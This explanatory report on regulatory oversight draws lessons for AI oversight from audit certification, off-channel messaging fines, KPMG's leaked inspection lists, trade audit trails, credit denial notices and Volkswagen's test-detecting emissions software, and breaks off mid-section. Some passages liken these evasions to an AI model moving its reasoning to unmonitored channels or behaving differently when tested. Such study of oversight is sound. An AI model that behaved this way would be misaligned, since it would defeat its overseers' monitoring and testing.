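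Certification has proved less powerful in court than the Act's wording suggests. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but the jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. A signature makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.

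### Business talk on private phones

Many bank employees discussed business with colleagues and clients on personal phones, through WhatsApp, iMessage and ordinary texts, which their employers did not archive. Finance Magnates dates the crackdown on these "off-channel" communications to December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). JPMorgan's policies banned the practice, but the SEC found that the supervisors responsible for enforcing the ban were breaking it too. The SEC also said the missing messages had hampered some of its other investigations.

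In 2022, 16 Wall Street firms together paid $1.1 billion. Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS each paid $125 million. By November 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms. *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an April 2026 SEC statement republished by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists 95 actions since fiscal year 2022, some of which covered several firms, and $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. The CFTC separately collected more than $1 billion.

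The fines led some banks to enforce their own rules. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Morgan Stanley had penalised employees by up to $1 million each for using such apps. Firms could also reduce their penalties by reporting their own violations. In September 2024 the SEC charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no penalty, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem.

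The policy changed with the SEC's leadership. The last large group of settlements came in January 2025, days before the new administration took office. The April 2026 statement disowned the whole campaign, saying the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had misused the SEC's resources. But the SEC has not refunded the firms. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC refused when firms that had settled early asked for the easier terms given to later ones. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* counted 60 new stand-alone cases of all kinds between October 2025 and March 2026, only two of them in the broker-dealer category.

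The absence of proven harm is weak evidence that the practice was harmless, because the firms did not keep the messages that might have shown harm. But many employees probably used WhatsApp simply because their clients did, and the fine for a missing message is the same whether it concerned lunch plans for a client meeting or a fraud. As of July 2026, Rule 17a-4 still required brokers to keep all business communications. The usual time limit for such penalties is five years, so a later SEC could pursue recent violations. A requirement that depends on enforcement can lapse without anyone repealing it, and a rule that covers only one channel, such as an AI model's written reasoning, encourages a similar shift to channels it doesn't cover.

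### An advance copy of the inspection list

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Each year its inspectors review the working papers from some of each large firm's audits. By 2014 they were finding serious faults in about half of the KPMG audits they examined, a higher share than at its main rivals.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and Sweet brought confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Two other PCAOB employees supplied more information over the next two years. One soon joined KPMG, and the other was hoping for a job there. The lists were valuable because auditors then had 45 days after issuing a report to complete the file, and the PCAOB normally announced its choices only after that. KPMG staff who knew the choices early could review those audits and improve the papers before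 the inspectors arrived, who would then see better work than the firm usually did.

The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner who had learned of the latest list reported it. The firm told the regulators and dismissed those involved. In June 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had shared answers. Others had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.

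Prosecutors charged six people, and in 2019 a jury convicted two of them, a senior KPMG partner and a PCAOB employee. The prosecution treated the inspection list as property that the defendants had taken from the PCAOB by fraud. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held, in an unrelated case, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property in this sense, which undercut the convictions. Making the leak of an inspection plan an offence in its own right would be safer, and proposals for independent audits of AI developers would need to include the same protection.

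### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and what it improved

Companies complained most about the cost of section 404. In a 2009 SEC survey, those that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls estimated the average cost at $2.87 million a year before regulators relaxed the requirements in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards. Many of these companies disliked the rule, so their estimates may be too high. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the auditor's opinion. This figure excludes the time of the company's own staff.

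Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared firms just above and just below $75 million of publicly held shares, the threshold below which firms could delay complying with section 404. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, so this is better evidence of the Act's effects than a comparison of companies before and after 2002, when the scandals themselves also made everyone more careful. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and made reported profits more cautious, but on balance it reduced the firms' market value. These results are weak evidence about large companies, because they come from small ones in the first years of the rule, when compliance was most expensive.

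The exemption also gave companies a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that firms near the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reported more bad news than they otherwise would have, all of which helps keep down the value of a firm's public shares. This behavior is a drawback of the threshold and makes the firms on either side of it less comparable.

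Estimates for the whole market are much less reliable. Zhang (2007) measured how US share prices moved on days when the Act advanced through Congress and found significant losses, which an early version of the paper put at $1.4 trillion. Leuz (2007) replied that other news in the same weeks, including the accounting scandals, could explain much of the fall. Event studies work poorly in cases like this, where the event is a response to a crisis that is still unfolding.

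There is also reasonable evidence of benefits. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins, Kinney and LaFond (2008) studied accruals, the amounts a company records as earned or owed before any cash changes hands. Accruals involve judgement, and if they match later cash flows poorly, someone has made mistakes or manipulated them. Companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals, which improved only at those whose auditors confirmed that they had fixed the problem. A company that repairs its controls may also have replaced its managers, so the repair may not explain all of the improvement.

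Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied the effects of exempting small companies from having an auditor check their controls. They estimated that between 2007 and 2014 the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. They also estimated that operating performance was $719 million lower because problems went unrepaired, and that share prices overstated the companies' value by $935 million because they did not reflect undisclosed weaknesses. Both larger figures depend on an estimate of how many exempt companies had unreported weaknesses, which nobody could observe directly.

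Inspecting auditors also seems to help. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in these countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might fail, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

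In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved and that costs had fallen over time. They also concluded that nobody could say whether the benefits exceeded the costs, because the Act applied to almost every listed company at once. The case for the Act looks stronger for large companies, which can spread the fixed cost over more business.

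### An audited record that was false

Audits improve reporting on average, but an auditor can still approve false accounts. Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said that the documents showing the deposits were forged and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

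An audit trail could have shown who entered Wirecard's bank balances and when, but the entries were false from the start and matched the forged documents behind them, so nobody would have had to alter the trail. The obvious defence was to ask the banks. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not checked directly with a Singapore bank where the company claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover Wirecard, which had no US listing, but auditors everywhere routinely confirm balances with the bank.

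Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, made matters worse when the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting at Wirecard in early 2019. It banned investors from betting against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, which include listed companies.

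### Taking the record out of the firm's hands

A regulator depends less on a firm's version of a record if it immediately collects its own copy. The SEC's largest attempt at this is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders to buy and sell US shares and options. Brokers must report each day's orders by the following morning. If the trade in the earlier example had been reported to the CAT, the clerk's change two days later would conflict with a copy outside the firm.

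The CAT grew out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts the fall at nearly $1 trillion. Officials needed almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to piece together incompatible data from many exchanges. The system they used to request data from brokers held only completed trades, so it was nearly useless for detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept.

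The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts what followed the 2010 crash. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build a single system, the consolidated audit trail (CAT). Each firm that handles an order gives it an identifier, and the CAT links these into a chain from the customer's first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The SEC did not approve the plan until 2016. The exchanges began reporting a year after the November 2017 deadline, and in 2019 they replaced the contractor with a FINRA subsidiary. They declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

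SEC staff used data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to study the surge in GameStop's share price in January 2021, and found that short sellers closing their positions accounted for only a small part of the buying. But CAT does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the futures trading that contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

The cost far exceeded the forecast:

| | Annual operating cost |
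|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| Initial budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | $156 million |

Much of the overrun came from trading volume. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. Governance probably contributed too, since the exchanges ran the system and could pass its costs to others. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* puts the cost of building the CAT at more than $500 million.

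In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement but left the database in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court objected that the SEC had let the exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers and their customers without updating its economic analysis. The SEC cut some requirements that September. In March 2026 it adopted a two-year funding model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on either side (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities also challenged that model. The SEC also let the operators save money by deleting data more than three years old (RegAlert, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026).

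Privacy has been the other main objection. The original plan would have gathered the Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of millions of investors in one place. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers and full birth dates in 2020 and Americans' names, addresses and birth years in 2025, then made the changes permanent in January 2026. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This keeps most of the database's value for surveillance and removes much of what a hacker would want. The dispute has continued, and in July 2026 the American Securities Association cited leaked SEC case files as evidence of continuing risk (Randall, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, 2026).

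On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. The proposal aims to save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall (2026) in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data as before. They would also have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, so that records from different firms can be put in order. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the exchange operators Nasdaq and Cboe, FINRA, Citadel and the main securities trade association had all supported public funding, and the SEC will take comments until 25 January 2027. The change would give the SEC a direct reason to control costs and would make the database depend on Congress approving the money every year.

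## Credit decisions: requiring reasons and checking that they are true

Audit trails leave out people's reasons, but US lenders have had to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s. A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send the customer an adverse action notice that states the main reasons. Statistical models often make these decisions, so checking whether the stated reasons are true is difficult in the same way as checking whether an AI model's written reasoning is faithful.

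### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. Written reasons make it harder for lenders to hide prejudice, and help applicants correct mistakes or improve their finances.

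Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, including one whose connection with repayment may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.

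But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so lenders usually give no more than four.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires lenders that rely on a credit report to identify the credit bureau that supplied it, disclose any credit score they used and list the key factors that lowered the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. These key factors do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires, because the lender may have refused the loan for a reason other than those that lowered the score.

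The applicant's rights also depend on where the data came from. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists separate rules for information from third parties other than credit bureaus. Under those rules, the applicant usually has to ask what the information was. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history, where the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. The Federal Reserve had just warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

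### One applicant, two lawful answers

Even for a simple scoring system, the law allows more than one explanation of why a lender refused someone. Suppose a card issuer awards points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 180, and an applicant scores 140.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
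| Payment history | 45 | 52 | 7 | 70 | 25 |
| Card balances | 25 | 40 | 15 | 46 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 34 | 14 | 36 | 16 |
| Recent applications | 28 | 33 | 5 | 35 | 7 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 23 | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 212 | 72 |

The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The issuer can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with everyone who applied. If the issuer states two reasons, the first method gives card balances and length of credit history, and the second gives payment history and card balances.

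The answers differ because people who barely pass have often missed payments too, so this applicant's payment record looks fairly ordinary beside theirs. If the record of missed payments is a mistake, only the second notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Neither notice is false under the regulation. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, even though the two methods can disagree. A reason is therefore legally true if an acceptable method produces it when applied to the real scoring system. An examiner who has the scorecard, the applicant's data and the averages can check this by repeating the subtraction. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the records of most consumer applications for 25 months.

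### When factors interact

In a scorecard, the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. Machine learning models can also use combinations of factors, which makes it harder to give the reason for a decision.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of default for a typical approved borrower, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. High card balances alone would raise the prediction to 7%, and a short credit history alone would raise it to 6%. For an applicant with both, the model predicts 16%, so the lender refuses. The lender would have approved the applicant if either factor had been absent.

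One way to split the 11 percentage points between the two factors is to use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort. The method starts from the typical borrower, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the prediction. It repeats this in every possible order and averages each factor's effect.

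| Order | Effect of high balances | Effect of short history |
|---|---|---|
| Balances first | +2 | +9 |
| History first | +10 | +1 |
| Average | +6 | +5 |

A lender that gave only one reason would name card balances, which lead by one point. This method divides the effect consistently, but it hides that most of the effect came from the factors in combination.

Shapley values also depend on the starting point, so the lender still has to choose a comparison group. In a scorecard that only adds points, these values reduce to the shortfalls in the earlier table. Starting from all applicants gives one column, and starting from those who just passed gives the other.

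Large models add practical difficulties. Five factors can be changed in 120 different orders, but nobody can try every order for hundreds of factors, so software tries a sample of the orders or uses shortcuts based on the model's structure. Many factors also overlap. An older model might use one measure of missed mortgage payments where a newer one uses separate measures for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. The influence of missed payments is then split among several factors, which may all fall outside the top four. A developer can also deliberately build a model that makes such explanations misleading.

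### Testing the explanations

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested how well commercial and free tools identify the factors behind a credit refusal. They worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, and used US credit bureau records of people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They trained several models to predict default and counted applicants with a predicted risk above 10% as refused. They then used each tool to identify four factors for each of the same 3,000 refused applicants.

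No one knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. In one test, they looked for a second applicant who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. In another test, they improved the four factors and recalculated the risk. They also compared the tools' answers with each other.

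The table shows average results for the two complex models, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table's Shapley tools selected the factors that raised the predicted risk most. LIME, another method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on cases similar to the applicant's.

| | Shapley tools | LIME tools | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
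| Lookalikes whom the model approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Applicants approved after the four factors improved | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Average change in predicted risk (percentage points) | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Factors in common between two tools, out of four | 1.8 | 0.3 | n/a |

The best tools clearly found factors that mattered, while LIME's choices were little better than random on the complex models. LIME did better on a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much like a scorecard. The model approved 18% of LIME's lookalikes, compared with 9% for the Shapley tools and 27% for random factors.

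Small choices in how a tool was used also affected the results. Some tools ranked Shapley values by size, ignoring direction, so they could list a factor that had helped the applicant. On the complex models, up to 24% of these tools' lookalikes were approved. A lender using well-regarded software could send thousands of people the wrong reasons because of one badly set option.

For the same refusal by the same complex model, the lists of four factors from even the better Shapley tools had an average of only 1.8 factors in common. Much of the difference was in detail. The overlap rose to about 2.3 when Blattner and Spiess grouped similar factors together, and the factors listed by the tools tended to be correlated.

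These tests rank tools against each other and against chance, but they cannot show that a given notice is true. Lenders translate technical factors into standard phrases called reason codes, and a lender can identify the right factor but describe it too vaguely. The researchers could not test this translation because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some factors.

### A limit on which models lenders may use

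The CFPB has addressed both complex models and vague descriptions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give the specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's press release said that the law does not let lenders use "technology that prevents them from providing specific and accurate reasons". Of the rules in the four precedents, this one comes closest to limiting AI architecture. It does not ban any particular kind of model, but a lender that cannot explain a model's decisions cannot lawfully use it for credit decisions.

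In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if that item was inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already accused the card company CompuCredit in 2008 of reducing limits for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

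Neither circular is in force as guidance. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, under new leadership. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the withdrawal notice, in which acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the agency would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

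The duty to give accurate reasons remains in force, because the circulars only interpreted existing law. The warning against ticking the closest item comes from Regulation B's appendix, and neither ECOA nor the regulation exempts complex models. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 made three changes, none of them to the notices. The most important removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The commentary in force after the amendments, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires accurate reasons and keeps both comparison methods.

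Private plaintiffs can also sue under ECOA. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn guidance in court. Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show people the data the AI used to refuse them and let them correct errors.

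There is reasonable evidence that explanation duties have influenced lenders' choice of models. Blattner and Spiess report that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that gave up much of its value, because they were unsure whether they could meet regulators' expectations. Some developers design the model around the explanation they will need to give. They commonly use a monotonicity constraint, which ensures that an increase in a factor always pushes the prediction in the same direction, so that another missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. Knight (2024) argues that existing law may force lenders to give up new techniques for little benefit to consumers, and proposes lighter rules for the notices.

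The notices are only one cause. Bank regulators also expect lenders to understand and test their models, and fair lending law gives lenders another reason to know what drives a decision. No study seems to have separated these effects.

Many lenders have used complex models anyway. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found card lenders using models with more than 1,000 inputs. The online lender Upstart built its business on machine learning and sends adverse action notices as other lenders do. Zest AI (2025), which sells explanation software and so has a commercial interest in the matter, accuses established firms of steering lenders towards "so-called 'interpretable' models" and maintains that its own method gives accurate reasons for complex ones. The duty to give reasons has probably slowed the adoption of some models and encouraged firms to develop better explanation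 tools, but it has not kept machine learning out of lending.

A standard measure of a credit model's accuracy is the probability that it ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. In the FinRegLab study, the logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871, so the simpler model got 18% of such pairs wrong and the more complex one about 13%.

This comparison overstates how much a simple design lowers the score, because the logistic regression used 44 factors and XGBoost used 652. A small neural network with the same 44 factors scored only 0.802. The six models that the software companies built are a better guide. They scored from 0.844 to 0.871 and included a 20-factor model designed for easy interpretation and a tree-based model with monotonicity constraints. The published results do not show which model got which score, but both of these models must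 have scored within 0.027 of the best and above the logistic regression.

In a 2018 competition held by the scoring company FICO, a team from Duke University built a model for home equity loans that people could read in full, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. Credit records are tables of named variables, which probably helps simple models match the accuracy of complex ones. Making a language model readable could reduce its accuracy more, because its hardest tasks depend on long chains of computation.

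### The European right to an explanation

European law addresses the problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a specific law or based on their consent. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, though they usually have to ask for it, unlike American applicants.

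The limits of both articles were unclear until two cases reached the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given her a score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which does not know how the bureau calculated the score. Developers and users of AI models could divide responsibility in the same way.

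The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This comes closer to telling people how to get approved than the American list of factors does.

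Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This gives the authority or court full access without making the method public, and a similar arrangement could suit AI reasoning that developers don't want to publish.

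Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies where other EU law does not already give such a right. The article was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it applies already. Lenders will probably treat the later date as their deadline.

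### Whether notices help, and how often they are wrong

The best evidence that notices help applicants concerns mistakes in credit reports. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notices as part of a wider system that lets people contest decisions based on inaccurate data. In a 2013 FTC study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports. About one in five had an error that a bureau then corrected, and for about one in 20 the correction was large enough to move them into a better risk category. The study did not measure how many people check their reports because of a notice.

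Information about credit can also change behaviour. In an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) found that those who received reminders to look at their credit score were slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. But these borrowers were shown a score rather than reasons for a decision, and they had not just been refused a loan. We lack direct evidence that the reasons in a notice help people get credit later.

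Blattner and Spiess also asked the software companies to find realistic changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per person, which would have won approval for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost, a more complex model, they suggested an average of 62, and only 36% would have been approved. About a quarter of the changes for each model were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in the real data. For roughly a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the four factors that explained the refusal. An accurate reason for a refusal is therefore often poor advice on how to get approved, and a rule that requires one short list to serve both purposes will probably fail at both.

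Nobody can say how often the stated reasons are false. The CFPB's annual fair lending reports regularly list faulty notices among the violations examiners cite most often, but that category includes late and missing notices as well as inaccurate ones, and the reports give no error rate for a random sample. In its January 2025 findings on card lenders, the CFPB said it had told institutions to test whether their methods identified the right reasons, which suggests that some had been sending notices without checking.

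Enforcement cases show that lenders sometimes give reasons carelessly. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled against General Motors' finance company, which had refused a man a car loan and told him only that his credit references were insufficient. The court held that this did not tell him what the problem was. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI models in lending. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest sent inaccurate notices. States can evidently enforce the duty to give accurate reasons when the federal agency is less active.

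Deliberately false reasons are harder to detect. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that employees had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent. Between 2015 and 2021 they refused many of these applicants and gave invented reasons in the denial notices. Supervisors had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. Each notice would have looked plausible on its own. An examiner could expose the pattern only by comparing these applicants with similar ones the bank had approved, or by finding someone willing to talk.

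## Vehicle emissions: testing a product that can recognise the test

An examiner who reads a lender's notices sees only what the lender chose to write. Vehicle regulators can measure the product itself by running a car in a laboratory and analysing its exhaust. But the manufacturer knows the test procedure in advance, and the car's software can often detect when the test is running.

### One test, known in advance

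Manufacturers need approval for a new model before they can sell it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate for each model year. In Europe, a national authority grants type approval, which is valid throughout the EU. In both systems the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle. The cycle that Europe used until 2017 took place indoors at 20 to 30°C and lasted just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed.

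A fixed test cycle lets two laboratories get the same result and treats all manufacturers alike. But manufacturers also know exactly which conditions count, and keeping a car clean in other conditions costs money. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Feeding some exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. A trap can store the NOx, but the engine burns extra fuel to empty it. A third method sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, and the driver has to keep refilling the tank. A car that runs these controls fully only during the test needs less fuel, fluid and maintenance on the road.

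### The truck engines of the 1990s

American regulators faced this problem on a large scale 17 years before the Volkswagen scandal. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the EPA tested heavy diesel engines on a cycle that simulated stop-and-go city driving. Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on highways, where the engines' computers switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx. The EPA said seven manufacturers had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the NOx the agency allowed.

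EPA head Carol Browner said of the engine makers, "They programmed the engine so that it knew when it was being tested" (Transport Topics, *EPA Fines Engine Makers*). The companies denied breaking the law and complained that the agency had known about the designs (Transport Topics, *'EPA Betrayed Us'*). The government's case against one of them, Cummins, was that it had not adequately disclosed its software, according to the official notice on govinfo.

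The companies settled in October 1998 for $83.4 million. EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* calls this the largest civil penalty ever for breaking environmental law, but it came to only about $64 per engine. Other commitments brought the total cost to more than $1 billion. The main one was to meet the 2004 emission standards by October 2002, 15 months early. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later asked for more time, and a federal court refused.

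The settlements also required the companies to measure emissions on the road, and West Virginia University developed portable equipment for this. Road testing then became a normal part of regulating truck engines, but regulators continued to rely on laboratory tests for cars.

### What counts as a defeat device

In US law, a defeat device is a type of auxiliary emission control device, which is any element of a vehicle's design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, and uses it to switch or adjust the emission controls. These devices are usually software, and a modern engine has many of them. Under eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, which covers heavy vehicles, such a device is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The rule for cars is nearly the same.

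The definition has four exceptions. The first applies when the official test already includes the conditions in which the device reduces emission control, since the measured result will show the device's effect. The second covers devices that protect the vehicle against damage or accidents. The third covers devices that do only what is needed to start the engine, and the fourth is for emergency vehicles. Most disputes concern the second exception, because nearly any reduction in emission control protects some part of the engine.

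A defeat device is defined by what it does, so the EPA does not have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. The EPA still needs to know that the device exists, so manufacturers must list and justify every auxiliary device when they apply for approval. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out this duty for cars. The current eCFR text for heavy engines also requires manufacturers to identify what each device senses and to describe two devices separately if they switch on under different conditions.

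The EPA can test vehicles in any conditions drivers might reasonably meet. If the agency suspects a defeat device, rules in the eCFR require the manufacturer to show that there isn't one. The agency also treats a certificate as covering only the design the manufacturer described, so selling a vehicle with undisclosed software is a violation even if the software isn't a defeat device.

### How Volkswagen's software worked

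Volkswagen admitted in 2017 that its engineers had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the upcoming US emissions limit and attract enough buyers. So they gave the car one mode for emissions tests and another for the road.

The EPA's notice of violation listed the signals that the software used to recognise a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The steering wheel is an obvious clue because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. *How They Did It* (2017), an analysis of the code by Moritz Contag and other computer scientists, found that the software also compared the distance travelled since the engine started with the profiles of the official driving cycles. The team detected a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 versions of engine software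 spanning eight years.

The regulators who approved these cars did not discover this. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, knew that diesel cars emitted more NOx on European roads than in the laboratory. It paid West Virginia University to test three American diesels. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the tests, the ICCT wanted to use American diesels to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

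The university's researchers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one of them as far as Seattle. They also ran the cars on rollers, where both Volkswagens met the US limit of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results in May 2014. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) gives the figures for the two Volkswagens:

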